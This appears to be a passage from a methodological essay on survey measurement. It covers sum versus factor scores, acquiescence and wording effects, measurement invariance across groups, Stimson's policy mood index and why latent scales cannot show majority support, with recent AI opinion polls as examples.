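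Four items are too few to separate the two people reliably. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.93, and the gap between the two estimates is only about 1.3 times its own standard error. A person who agrees with every item has no finite estimate, because their answers become more probable the higher θ goes. Researchers therefore often assume that positions follow a normal distribution, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average.

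### Whether simple sums are good enough

Many researchers add up or average the answers instead of estimating weights. Sums and averages rank people in the same order. McNeish and Wolf object that using a sum is equivalent to using a factor model in which every item has the same loading and the same error variance, and that researchers should justify those assumptions like any others. In the ability data, they point to two pupils who both scored 28 in total, one by doing well on the verbal tests and the other by doing well on the speed tests. The one-dimensional factor model gave the first pupil a score of 1.43 and the second −0.88.

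The example is weaker evidence against sums than it appears. The one-dimensional model fits those data badly, and its dimension is almost entirely verbal, so the gap mostly reflects one pupil's stronger verbal skill. Pupils need separate verbal and speed scores, whether a researcher uses sums or factor scores. When McNeish and Wolf separated the two groups of tests, sums shared 99% of their variance with factor scores for verbal skill and 96% for speed.

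Widaman and Revelle (2023), in *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time*, continue a defence of sums that they began in a reply to McNeish and Wolf. Their main argument is that adding up answers does not require equal loadings. If the items share one dimension, the sum measures it, and unequal loadings only change how a researcher should calculate the sum's reliability:

reliability of the sum = (sum of loadings)² / ((sum of loadings)² + sum of remainder variances)

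For four standardized items with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, this gives 6.76 / (6.76 + 2.26), or 0.75. The best weights would raise the reliability to 0.78, about as much as adding a fifth item of average quality would. The sum and the weighted score would correlate at 0.98.

Estimated weights also vary from sample to sample, unlike equal weights. A test with 14 personality items supported Widaman and Revelle's side of the argument. Each of 100 runs estimated weights from a different random group of 200 people and used them to compute factor scores for the other 3,800. Sums and factor scores had almost the same average correlations with ten outcomes, including health, exercise and smoking. The largest difference was 0.25 for factor scores versus 0.24 for sums.

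Small differences between sum scores and factor scores can still matter when a score decides what happens to someone. *Psychometric properties of sum scores and factor scores differ* reports simulations in which the two correlated at 0.96 or 0.98. Factor scores were more reliable by 0.04 to 0.07 and correctly identified 4 to 8 percentage points more of the people truly above a cut-off, which could be important in diagnosing depression. Widaman and Revelle accept that factor scores may suit high-stakes decisions but hold that sum scores are adequate for much research.

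In research, the choice of scoring method can also change whether a result is statistically significant, even when it barely changes the estimate. McNeish and Wolf compared pupils at two schools and found a significant difference in speed when they used sum scores, but not when they used latent-variable methods. The estimated difference was 0.28 standard deviations with sum scores and 0.26 or 0.34 with the two latent-variable methods. *What you see is not what you get*, which used an extensive database of personality research, found that the two kinds of score gave similar group differences on average, although the size of the discrepancy varied considerably from scale to scale.

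Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, point out that item response theory justifies using sums to rank people. Under many item response models for yes-or-no items, people with higher sums tend to have higher latent positions. People with the same sum can still differ, as in the case of Anna and Ben. McNeish (2025), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, has no major disagreement with the mathematics but doubts that it will improve practice, because researchers may take it as permission to add up answers without checking anything. In a rejoinder, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom agree that in many cases researchers should first show that an item response model fits. They add that a sum is easier to explain and defend, since people taking a test cannot know in advance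 how a statistical procedure will weight their answers.

For public opinion, the evidence supports using simple averages in most cases. In the American National Election Studies, averages and factor scores built from the same issue items correlate at 0.97 or higher, so the findings on stability would have been much the same without the factor weights. Correctly deciding which items belong together matters far more. But averages fail when people have answered different items, because agreeing with three mild statements is not the same as agreeing with three harsh ones. Researchers then need a model that estimates the difficulty of each item.

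### Items that reflect an attitude and items that define an index

All these models assume that the attitude causes the answers. Psychologists call a measure that works this way reflective. If a person becomes more favourable to government help, their answers to all the items should tend to move in that direction. The items should therefore correlate, and a researcher can replace one with another of similar quality without changing what the scale measures.

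In a formative measure, the items jointly define the score. An index of social advantage might combine income, education and occupation. Someone who loses a well-paid job becomes less advantaged by this definition, but does not become less educated. The items need not correlate, so a low alpha is not necessarily a fault. Dropping education would change what the index means. Averaging the items still reduces independent random error, but it is a poorer remedy for wording effects, because if the question about one part of the index is misleading, the other questions may not cover that part at all.

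A researcher has to decide from the meaning of the items whether one attitude could plausibly produce all the answers, as a reflective measure assumes, because the calculation does not show this. McNeish and Wolf acknowledge that the formula for a sum looks more formative than reflective, since it computes the score from the items, but they note that the two approaches often give similar results in practice.

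Flanders and Nungsari faced this decision in *Conditional Values* (October 2026), a study of attitudes towards AI. They used provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries, of whom 33,803 gave an opinion on whether AI was good or bad for humanity. Most of the others had not heard of AI or did not know. To see which other values went with a favourable answer, they grouped 192 items into eleven measures, which they call "formative summaries". They do not treat the items in each measure as interchangeable effects of one latent trait.

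The contents of the measures support that choice. One of them combines 41 items on personal autonomy, democratic voice, membership of civic groups and political participation. A person who belongs to several groups but feels powerless could get the same score as a person who feels in control and belongs to none. If such a measure correlates with favourable views of AI, only some of its items may be responsible, and the overall score cannot show which.

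Alpha for the multi-item measures ranges from 0.503 for redistributive protection, which has four items, to 0.899 for institutional legitimacy, which has 43. Most of the difference comes from the number of items. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards gives an average correlation between items of about 0.20 for redistributive protection and 0.17 for institutional legitimacy, so the 43 items are, if anything, slightly less closely related than the four. Flanders and Nungsari rightly treat their alphas as diagnostics, not as tests of validity.

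A single item measured general optimism about science and technology, the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI. A second item, on whether policy should follow scientific evidence, was considered but left out because it called for a different judgement. A person can think that science makes the world better and still want elected politicians to overrule scientists. Leaving the item out kept the measure's meaning clear but gave up any reduction in random error it might have brought.

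### Estimating the position of a group

Most opinion polls ask each person too few questions on a subject to estimate that person's position. Caughey and Warshaw (2015), in *Dynamic Estimation of Latent Opinion Using a Hierarchical Group-Level IRT Model*, instead estimate the average position of a group, such as people of a certain background in one state. This can work even if each person answered only one question, as long as the polls together contain many questions and many people.

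The method still starts from an item response model for individuals, but adds an assumption about how positions vary within a group. Suppose that they follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the individual model uses a normal curve instead of the very similar logistic one, the share of the group that agrees with an item is

share agreeing = Φ((μ − b) / √(σ² + 1/a²))

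Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Because this formula uses a different curve, a discrimination of 1.7 in the earlier formula becomes about 1 here. The researcher knows the share agreeing from the polls and estimates the other quantities by fitting the formula to many groups and items at once.

The difficulties from the "welfare" example show why this helps. One state might have an average position of −0.2 and another an average of 0.2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A poll in the first state asks about "assistance to the poor", and 59% want more spending. A poll in the second asks about "welfare", and 23% do. Comparing only these percentages would make the first state look far more generous. A model that used each item's difficulty, estimated from other polls that had asked both questions, would correctly place the second state higher.

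Estimates for small groups are noisy, so Caughey and Warshaw's model also uses data from similar groups and from the same group in neighbouring years. They then weight the groups to match each state's population. They estimated the average policy liberalism of every American state in each year from 1972 to 2012, although few of the polls had asked enough questions to estimate each respondent's liberalism.

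Later models of this kind can estimate several dimensions at once. In simulations that satisfied all the model's assumptions, with 50 groups, 50 items and 100,000 people answering one item each, the estimated group averages correlated with the true ones at more than 0.99. When the spread of positions differed greatly between simulated groups, the model's uncertainty estimates were too small. On the British redistribution questions, a model that divided people into only 30 groups by income, education and country produced nearly the same two dimensions as an analysis of individual answers, with correlations above 0.9 between the two sets of loadings.

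Group-level models usually assume that an item has the same difficulty and discrimination in every group. If people in one state take "welfare" to mean pensions and people in another take it to mean payments to the unemployed, part of that difference in interpretation will appear in the estimates as a difference in attitude.

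## Wording effects that averaging leaves in place

Averaging does not remove an error that a person makes on every item, such as agreeing with whatever an interviewer reads out. The earlier model of an answer needs another term for this shared error:

answer = attitude + shared error + item-specific error

Each person has a single value of the shared error, which enters all their answers, and a fresh item-specific error for each item. Averaging K answers reduces only the second kind:

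error variance of the average = shared variance + (item-specific variance) / K

The error variance of the average score never falls below the variance of the error that the items share, however many items the scale has. If the answers to each item have a variance of 1, with 0.49 from the attitude, 0.10 from shared error and 0.41 from item-specific error, the error variance of the average cannot fall below 0.10.

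| Items in the scale | Error variance of the average | Share of the average's variance due to the attitude | Coefficient alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.182 | 73% | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.121 | 80% | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.104 | 82% | 0.99 |

If all the error were item-specific, the attitude would account for 95% of the variance with 20 items and 99% with 100. Alpha does not separate shared error from the attitude, because both make the items correlate. A factor model would likewise treat the mixture of attitude and shared error as one latent dimension, and would estimate each item's loading at 0.77 instead of 0.70.

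The formula does not account for a phrase that shifts everyone's answers by the same amount, as the word "welfare" may. If every item contains the phrase, the sample's average score shifts by that full amount.

### Statements that all point the same way

Many attitude scales consist of statements that people agree or disagree with. Some people tend to agree whatever the statement says, which psychologists call acquiescence. If every statement in a scale of economic views is left-wing, these people will look more left-wing than they are. More than a hundred studies have found acquiescence, according to *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010). The paper lists three explanations, all with some evidence. Some people agree out of politeness, others defer to an interviewer or researcher they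 see as higher in status, and others take a short cut, because looking for reasons to accept a statement comes more naturally than looking for reasons to reject it.

Researchers can detect acquiescence by randomly splitting a sample and giving the two halves opposite statements. One half might be asked whether they agree that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, and the other half whether they agree that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Without acquiescence, the share who agree with the first statement should equal the share who disagree with the second.

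The usual remedy for a tendency to agree with statements whatever their content is a balanced scale, in which half the statements express left-wing views and half express right-wing ones. After the researcher recodes the answers so that a high score always means a left-wing view, this tendency raises a person's score on the left-wing statements and lowers it on the right-wing ones, so the two effects cancel. A scale with four left-wing statements and two right-wing ones keeps (4 − 2) / 6, or a third, of the error, and therefore a ninth of its variance.

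If the shared error in the table were all acquiescence, balancing the 20-item scale would raise the attitude's share of the variance from 80% to 96%. Alpha would fall from 0.97 to 0.95, so a researcher who chose the scale with the higher alpha would choose the unbalanced one, even though it measures the attitude less well. Alpha would fall because statements that point in opposite directions would correlate less strongly than statements that point the same way.

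Acquiescence can also make unrelated attitudes look related. Two unbalanced 20-item scales of this kind would correlate at 0.16 even if the attitudes behind them were unrelated, because people who tend to agree with statements would score high on both. Evans and Heath (1995), in *The Measurement of Left-Right and Libertarian-Authoritarian Values*, compared balanced and unbalanced scales for two dimensions on which political scientists often place voters. A false correlation between these dimensions could suggest that people's economic views go together with their views on personal freedom when they do not. Swatton (2024), in *Agree to agree*, points out that many ready-made datasets still contain unbalanced scales. He proposes a statistical correction for scales in which every statement points the same way, and applies it to British measures of political belief.

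In *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*, Saris, Krosnick and Shaeffer (2005) doubt that balancing a scale with reversed statements is a good remedy for people's tendency to agree. Reversed statements often contain a negative, which makes them harder to process. They cite an experiment in which people misjudged 35% of statements like "6 is not an even number" but only 2% of affirmative ones. Balancing also gives a person who agrees with everything a score in the exact middle of the scale, although nothing suggests that such people hold moderate views.

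The 2005 paper also gives an argument for balanced sets of statements. If the people who acquiesce mostly have no opinion, a better question would only draw random answers from them. A balanced set at least lets the researcher identify them, because they agree with statements that contradict each other.

### Separating the attitude from the answer format

Using the same answer format for every item can create shared error even without acquiescence. Some people take "strongly" in "agree strongly" to mean an extreme position, and others take it to mean that they are sure. If each person applies their own reading to every item, the answers will correlate for reasons unrelated to the subject.

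Researchers measure such effects with a multitrait-multimethod design, which asks about several subjects (the traits) in several formats (the methods). If answers about two subjects correlate more strongly when the format is the same than when it differs, the extra correlation comes from the format. Saris and colleagues use this model:

answer = h × systematic part + random error

systematic part = v × attitude + m × method effect

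When every variable except the random error is rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, h² is the item's reliability. Its validity, v², is the share of the systematic variance that comes from the attitude, and the rest, m² = 1 − v², comes from the format. Saris and colleagues call the product of reliability and validity the item's quality, which is the share of the variance in the answers that comes from the attitude.

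A full design would ask every person every question in three formats, which is tiring and lets people repeat their earlier answers. Saris and colleagues used a split-ballot version in which each person answered in only two formats. Everyone answered in the first format during the main interview, and random groups answered in other formats about an hour later. They ran four of these experiments in the European Social Survey, which interviews samples of the public across Europe.

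The experiments compared agree/disagree items with item-specific ones, whose answer options describe the quantity of interest directly. For example, one group agreed or disagreed that doctors usually discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it. Another group answered the item-specific version by rating how often doctors do this, from never to always.

| Subject | Countries | Quality of item-specific items | Quality of agree/disagree items |
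|---|---|---|---|
| How doctors treat patients | 14 | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.37 to 0.40 with "usually", 0.18 to 0.20 with "rarely" |
| The respondent's own job | 10 | 0.80 | 0.58 to 0.64 (options from "not at all true" to "very true") |
| How many immigrants to admit | 23 | 0.85 to 0.89 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Effects of immigration | 23 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.44 to 0.47 |

The first row omits a question about whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients. Respondents had little way of knowing the answer, and the question's quality was below 0.5 in every format.

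The lower quality of the job items came from random error, so averaging would help, but that of the immigration items came mostly from the format. The agree/disagree items on how many immigrants to admit had an average reliability of 0.82 but an average validity of only 0.61. Averaging a great many such items would remove the random error, but only 61% of the variance in the resulting score would come from attitudes, and the other 39% would come from the way people use the format. When the agree/disagree items on the effects of immigration had eleven answer options instead of five, their quality fell to between 0.21 and 0.32.

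The gap in the third row probably overstates how much the agree/disagree format lowers quality. When one group answered the item-specific questions again in the later questionnaire, the quality of those questions was 0.76 or 0.77, so part of their advantage came from being in the main interview. The two versions also asked slightly different things. The item-specific questions asked whether the country should allow many, some, a few or no immigrants of a given kind, while the agree/disagree statements all said that it should allow "more". Someone content with a high level of immigration could choose "many" three times and then disagree with "more" three times. In the model, that consistent difference would appear as an effect of the format.

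The Finnish experiment that produced the earlier estimate of 23% random error in issue questions found almost no error from answer formats. In April 2023, 3,175 members of an online panel rated ten political proposals from good to bad on two occasions, 9.6 days apart on average. The researchers varied whether the scale had five or eleven points and whether the good or the bad end came first. These two features together accounted for less than 1% of the variance. Five points worked slightly better than eleven, as opinions accounted for 78% of the variance on the five-point scale and 75% on the eleven-point scale.

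The Finnish and European results are compatible because the Finnish design could detect only error that changed from one version to another. All the versions asked people to rate proposals as good or bad, and the researchers counted as acquiescence only the extra effect of listing the good end first. A person inclined to call any proposal good would have done so in every version, and the model would have treated that habit as opinion. The experiment shows that the number and order of the options matter little, but it provides weaker evidence about how rating a proposal differs from answering a more specific question.

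Shared error also complicates the evidence that Americans' issue scales are stable. A person who agrees with every statement in both 1992 and 1996 will have a stable score whether or not their views are stable. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* applies a multitrait-multimethod factor model to its American panels to separate the effects of question format from preferences. It still finds high stability, so habits of answering are unlikely to explain most of the stability that Ansolabehere and colleagues found by averaging. The pattern also held at different levels of political sophistication. This need not contradict Freeder and colleagues, who found the widest gaps when they sorted people by knowledge of the parties' positions instead of general political knowledge.

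### A loaded word in every item

Political scientists often measure authoritarianism, a preference for conformity over personal autonomy, by asking which quality in each of several pairs, such as obedience and self-reliance, is more important for a child to have. Because the word "child" applies to every pair, any effect it has on the answers is present throughout the scale. Peterson and Swartz (2025), in *Boys, girls, and children*, tested for such an effect by randomly assigning people in three American surveys, with 650, 1,684 and 2,446 respondents, to answer about a child, a boy or a girl.

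In the first survey, which used the standard four items, the average score for "girl" was almost a full point out of four below the scores for "child" and "boy". In the second, it was 0.60 points below "child" and 0.85 below "boy". The third survey had eight items, and "girl" scored 0.88 points out of eight below "child". As a share of the scale's range, the gap between "girl" and "child" was 15% in the second survey and 11% in the third. The longer scale did a little better, probably because three of its items drew about the same answers for a girl as for a child. If the word had affected all eight items equally, doubling the number of items would not have reduced the gap as a share of the range.

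Peterson and Swartz had expected the opposite result, since traditional stereotypes hold that girls should be more obedient and polite than boys. In the third survey, the gap between "boy" and "girl" was largest among people who scored low on hostile sexism, a measure of antagonistic attitudes towards women. Among those who scored highest, the word made no discernible difference. The low scorers may have disliked the suggestion that girls in particular should be obedient, which could explain the unexpected result.

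As a result, sexism was strongly related to authoritarianism scores when the items were about girls but unrelated when they were about boys. The word "girls" had lowered the average score and made the whole scale partly a measure of sexism. Adding more items about girls would measure that mixture more precisely. The practical harm was limited, though, because authoritarianism's links with most of the other political variables hardly changed.

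### The surrounding questions

The other questions in a survey can affect answers to an item as much as the item's own wording. In April 2019, a telephone survey of 1,100 American adults accidentally asked twice whether a small business owner should be free to refuse service to gay and lesbian people on religious grounds. Support was 38% when the question appeared among others about gay and transgender rights, and 30% when it appeared later, among questions about refusing service to various minorities.

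The different answer options do not seem to have caused the gap. Among respondents who heard the question first in its group, 42% were in favour the first time and 40% the second. In the later group, support was 24% when the questions began with Muslims and 28% when they began with Jews. Comparing gay people with religious minorities apparently led some respondents to think about discrimination instead of religious liberty.

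The survey asked the questions within each group in random order, which stops any one neighbouring question from affecting everyone but does not remove the influence of the group as a whole. If a scale were built from the later questions, the comparison with other minorities would affect nearly every answer, and the items would correlate well. Researchers have no obviously neutral setting to use instead, because people disagree about whether such refusals are a matter of liberty or of discrimination.

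Researchers can reduce shared error by varying its sources. Suppose that a 20-item scale uses five formats for four items each, and that each format has its own independent effect with a variance of 0.10. The average then keeps a variance of 0.02 from format effects, compared with 0.10 if every item used the same format. The same reasoning applies to loaded terms and to the position of questions in the survey. The drawback is that respondents must keep adjusting to new instructions, and the method reduces error only from sources the researcher has thought to vary.

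### Testing whether items work the same way in every group

An error that is common in one group and rare in another can distort a comparison between them. Comparing Republicans' and Democrats' scores on a scale of egalitarian views assumes that the items relate to the latent dimension in the same way in both parties. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. It also matters when comparing countries, or groups of people who rate the answers of AI systems and understand "helpful" differently.

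An item breaks the condition if people at the same latent position but in different groups have different chances of agreeing with it. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1.7 in both groups, but a difficulty of 0 in one and 0.5 in the other. A person at latent position 0 then has a 50% chance of agreeing in the first group and 30% in the second.

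To test for this, a researcher fits a model that gives each group its own parameters, then makes some of them equal across groups and checks whether the fit becomes much worse. If the model still fits about as well with equal loadings or discriminations, it is reasonable to compare how the attitude relates to other variables in each group. Comparing average attitudes also requires equal difficulties or, in a factor model, equal intercepts (the answers expected from a person at a latent position of 0). Researchers call this stricter condition scalar invariance.

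The test cannot detect a shift that affects every item equally, because a latent dimension has no natural zero. If every item is 0.5 harder in one group, the answers look exactly as they would if that group's attitudes were 0.5 lower. Researchers therefore have to assume that some items, called anchors, work the same way in both groups. Randomly assigning the wordings avoids this problem, because any difference between the groups beyond sampling error must then come from the wording.

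Peterson and Swartz ran these tests on their three wordings, "child", "boy" and "girl". In all three surveys, the data were consistent with equal discriminations across the wordings, but forcing the difficulties to be equal made the fit significantly worse. The items tracked the dimension about equally well under each word, but the wording changed the position on it at which people chose the more authoritarian answer. This matches their other results, in which the averages changed a good deal and most correlations did not.

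People are not randomly assigned to existing groups, and many established scales fail the test. *ANES Scales Often Do Not Measure What You Think They Measure* (Pietryka and MacIntosh 2022) examined 13 common scales from the 2012 and 2016 American National Election Studies, including authoritarianism, egalitarianism and racial resentment. Violations appeared across many scales and groups. They often distorted the size of a difference between groups and sometimes its direction, so a study could report the wrong group as more egalitarian.

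Sometimes a researcher can repair a scale by removing the items that work differently across groups. Pietryka and MacIntosh (2013), in *An Analysis of ANES Items*, found that common scales of political knowledge did not allow valid comparisons between many groups, but that a subset of the questions did. The shorter scale contains more random error, and the researcher still has to assume which items were sound when choosing which to keep.

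### Whether failed invariance rules out comparison

Scales used across many countries rarely pass tests of scalar invariance, and some methodologists conclude that researchers should not compare the countries' averages. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Non-Invariance?*. They argue that scales fail these tests largely because of the arithmetic of fixed end points, and that failure need not mean people in different countries understand the questions differently.

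For example, if 95% of people in one country agree with one yes-or-no item and 70% agree with another, the correlation between the items cannot exceed 0.35, because almost everyone gave the same answer to the first. In a country where half the people agree with each item, the correlation could be as high as 1. Factor loadings would be much weaker in the first country even if everyone understood the words in the same way. Welzel and colleagues add that failed invariance did not affect how their scales related to other variables, which they regard as the better test.

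Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered answers already allow for end points. They also object that Welzel and colleagues don't adequately justify treating values as formative, meaning that the items define the score. Third, they argue that testing the scale against other variables assumes that the scores are comparable. If people in rich countries read the items in a way that raised their scores, this bias would make the scale correlate with national wealth, and the correlation would look like support for the scale. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) respond in *Against the Mainstream*, where they offer a mathematical proof that large differences between group averages make invariance tests fail on scales with fixed end points.

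Both sides are right about the weakness of the other's evidence, since a failed test can come from arithmetic and a plausible correlation can come from bias. The practical importance of a failed test depends on the data. In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt (2025) examined trust in other people and in political institutions, using data from 546,954 respondents to the European Social Survey in 39 countries. Neither kind of trust met the usual standard for scalar invariance across countries, but the countries' plain averages correlated at 0.98 or higher with scores that adjusted for the differences between items. The plain averages made the estimates look too certain, however. In the first round, 5.8% of the confidence intervals for different countries' political trust overlapped when Bratt used plain averages, compared with 9.8% for the adjusted scores.

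This result supports Welzel and colleagues for rough rankings of countries, at least on trust. It is less reassuring about small differences, such as those between men and women in one country, because a modest bias could be as large as the difference. Bratt also notes that a correlation across many countries can be 0.98 even when there is a serious error about one or two of them. Averaging over thousands of respondents does not remove an error that most people in a country share.

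Bratt concludes that measures can pass invariance tests without being equivalent. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round replaced interviewers with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Bratt expected people to report less trust with no interviewer to impress, which would make those countries' scores misleadingly low compared with the others, and used the change to check whether invariance tests detect a known problem. If the change lowered all the trust answers by similar amounts, researchers could not use an invariance test to tell it from a real fall in trust.

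## Why a latent scale does not show what the majority wants

A latent scale has no natural zero, so researchers usually set zero at the average of their sample. On a scale of support for government help, about half the sample would then score above zero whether most people favored such help or opposed it.

In the item response model, the probability that a person agrees with an item depends only on a(θ − b), where a is the item's discrimination, θ is the person's position and b is the item's difficulty. The scale's zero point is a convention, because adding 5 to every position and difficulty leaves θ − b, and so the predicted answers, unchanged. The unit is also a convention, because doubling the positions and difficulties while halving the discriminations doesn't change the predicted answers either.

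A claim about majority support depends on where the scale's zero is. As long as the items keep working in the same way, researchers can still rank people on the scale, compare groups and follow change over time without knowing where zero is.

### Three wordings of one proposal

Suppose three polling firms ask random samples of the same population about one proposal, each in its own words. All three wordings have a discrimination of 1.5, and attitudes are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

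| Wording | Difficulty | Chance that a person with an average attitude agrees | Share of the population that agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | −0.8 | 77% | 70% |
| Middle | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Harsh | 0.6 | 29% | 35% |

One firm reports a large majority in favour, another an even split, and the third a large majority against, although nobody's attitude changes between polls. The model fully explains why the results differ, but it provides no basis for calling any one of them correct.

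The middle wording has a difficulty of 0 because the researcher put zero at the average attitude, not because the wording is neutral. Adding 0.8 to every position and difficulty would give the mild wording a difficulty of 0 and put 79% of people above zero. Subtracting 0.6 instead would give the harsh wording a difficulty of 0 and put 27% above zero. In both cases, predicted agreement with the mild, middle and harsh wordings would still be 70%, 50% and 35%.

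Change is easier to interpret than the level of support. If everyone's position rises by 0.3, agreement goes from 70% to 77% with the mild wording, from 50% to 58% with the middle one, and from 35% to 42% with the harsh one. All the firms would report a rise of similar size, but they would still disagree about whether most people support the proposal.

Real polls can differ by this much. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls with different wordings. In September 2026, 55% of Americans told CBS News/YouGov that AI companies should stop or slow down development, and about a week later 77% told Quinnipiac much the same. Quinnipiac added "until their safety can be evaluated" to its options, which gives respondents a reason and suggests that the delay would be temporary. The firms also drew separate samples, so wording may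 not account for the whole gap. All five polls found a majority worried about the pace or in favour of slowing down. Among Republicans, though, the figure was 41% in the CBS poll and between 54% and 59% in the three others with results by party.

The wording of an immigration question can determine whether a majority supports a policy. Morris (2026), in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact on results*, reports that 76% of Americans support a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants, while 45% support "amnesty" for essentially the same people.

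### Policy mood

The political scientist James Stimson has used an index called policy mood to track American opinion over decades in which the survey questions changed. The index estimates how far the public leans towards liberal policies, such as higher spending on public programmes. The annual series on Stimson's *Data* page runs from 1952 to 2024.

Pollsters ask about whatever is in dispute at the time, so most questions disappear after a few years. One version of the index used 154 questions over 65 years but had data for only 3,308 of the 10,010 combinations of question and year. Stimson (2017), in *The Dyad Ratios Algorithm for Estimating Latent Public Opinion*, explains how to build a continuous series despite the gaps.

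For each question and year, Stimson calculates liberal answers as a percentage of all liberal and conservative answers, leaving out neutral ones. Because "there is no science of question wording", nobody knows how much support a question should draw. Stimson therefore compares each question only with itself, dividing its score in one year by its score in another. The method is named after these pairs of scores, which are called dyads.

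Suppose a question about health care scored 46 in 2022 and 50 in 2024, while one about welfare scored 27 and 30. The levels are far apart, but the ratios of 2022 to 2024 are similar, at 0.92 and 0.90. If 2024 is given an arbitrary value of 100, the estimate for 2022 is the average of 92 and 90, or 91. Questions that pollsters asked in both 2020 and 2022 are then used to estimate 2020 from the 2022 value, and the same step is repeated back to the first year.

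Working backwards gives later questions more influence, so Stimson also works forwards from the first year and averages the two series. The procedure smooths out some of the jumps caused by sampling error. It also weights each question by its squared correlation with the estimated series, and repeats the calculation until the weights stop changing.

At first, the index shows only movement relative to an arbitrary 100. The software then sets its level using the weighted mean and standard deviation of the original questions. Stimson explains in Mother Jones' *James Stimson Answers My Questions About the Stimson Mood Index* (2019) that a score of 69 for 2018 means that about 69% chose the liberal options on the typical question that year. The Comparative Agendas Project's *Policy Mood Dataset Updated* (2019) reports that this score was the highest in the series, just above 1961. The method supports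 calling 2018 a record, since that is a claim about movement, whereas the headline of CNN's *The US is in a VERY liberal mood right about now* (2019) is a claim about the level.

The level depends on what pollsters happened to ask. If they had asked about milder proposals, the same public would have scored higher. Leaving out neutral answers also pushes the score above the percentage of respondents in favour. Stimson gives the example of a question about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, on which 50% support the law, 10% are neutral and 40% oppose it. That question scores 50 / 90, or 56.

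A question can move the index to the left even when most people give the conservative answer. Gallup asks Americans whether their federal income taxes are too high, too low or about right. Hardly anyone says "too low", but the share who say "about right" rises and falls with liberal answers to other questions. When more people say "about right", Stimson sees "a conservative majority that is moving toward liberalism".

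McGann (2014), in *Estimating the Political Center from Aggregate Data*, objects that the ratios are arbitrary. A rise in liberal answers from 10% to 20% counts as much as one from 40% to 80%. The result can also depend on which side the researcher counts. A rise from 20% to 40% doubles the liberal share but cuts the conservative share by a quarter, from 80% to 60%. McGann proposes an item response model for whole populations, similar to Caughey and Warshaw's, which treats the two sides alike.

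Stimson's and McGann's methods gave estimates for Britain that correlated at 0.71 from 1950 to 2005, and at 0.91 from 1963, when polls became more plentiful. The flaw in the ratios therefore has little effect on the overall trend, though it can affect the timing. Stimson's method shows Britain moving right until Margaret Thatcher won the 1979 election, while McGann's shows it turning back to the left after 1976. McGann's model does not solve the problem of the level, because it too expresses the result as the chance of a left-wing answer to a typical question.

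### A ranking of AI policies

Ranking many policies in a single survey is another way to avoid relying on the level of support. CSAIP, an advocacy group that works on how to share the economic gains from AI, did this in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (August 2026). With the polling firm Blue Rose Research, it tested 79 economic policies, including wage insurance and a national wealth fund. Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy, then chose to support or oppose it, with no undecided option. CSAIP tested so many because "all popularity is relative", and it plans to keep updating the ranking.

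CSAIP also reports majorities, which are less secure than its ranking. It found more support than opposition for 61 of the 79 policies, and a lead of at least 15 percentage points for 48. If the format or the arguments had moved 7.5% of respondents from opposing to supporting each policy, every lead would have grown by 15 points. Without that shift, only about 48 policies would have had more support than opposition, but the ranking would be the same.

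Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI directly, 31 had majority support. So did 30 of the 31 policies that did not mention AI, if CSAIP counted majorities the same way throughout. When almost every ordinary economic proposal has majority support, a majority is easy to get, so a policy's support relative to the others is more informative.

A ranking can still be wrong if the arguments were more persuasive for some policies than for others. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes an earlier Blue Rose report on AI as a messaging document for the Democratic Party. That criticism is about a different survey, but anyone who writes 79 pairs of arguments has many chances to favour one policy over another.

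### Giving the scale a meaningful zero

Researchers can give zero a meaning by tying it to something outside the scale, most commonly current law. If a survey asks whether the government should do more than now, less or about the same, a majority for "more" shows which way most people want policy to move, but not how far. This interpretation also assumes that people know what the government already does.

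This zero also moves when policy changes. A person who thinks the government should spend $100 billion on a programme will answer "more" when it spends $80 billion and "less" when it spends $120 billion. Policy mood includes many questions of this kind, which may partly explain its swings. In 2012, under Barack Obama, Good Authority reported that Americans were more conservative than at any point since 1952, but policy mood reached its most liberal level on record just six years later, under Donald Trump. Political scientists call this pattern thermostatic. Good Authority explains that the public shifts against the current president's policies as the status quo changes or seems to change. Caughey and Warshaw left these "more or less" questions out of their estimates. Their series still correlates at 0.78 with Stimson's policy mood, so the swings are probably not just a product of the moving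 zero.

In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2015) used the positions of the political parties instead. On each of 12 issues, respondents chose among seven concrete policies. The third was the typical Democratic position, the fifth was the typical Republican position, and the fourth was a compromise between them, usually current law. The first two and last two went further than most politicians in either party. Research assistants had catalogued the positions of every US senator to decide where each policy belonged in this order.

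On the typical issue, about 45% of the public chose one of the four outer options. The results show where people stand relative to politicians, but the placements rely on human judgement and would need redoing whenever a party changed its position. There may also be no majority for any of the seven options.

Anchoring works issue by issue, but a scale that combines several issues can hide what the majority wants on each one. Broockman imagines a district with five voters and five issues, where most voters take the liberal side on every issue but every voter holds some conservative views. If each voter is liberal on three issues, they all score 60%. A representative who sides with the majority on all five issues scores 100% and appears far to the left of the district. The representative would have to vote against the majority twice to score 60% and seem to match the voters perfectly.

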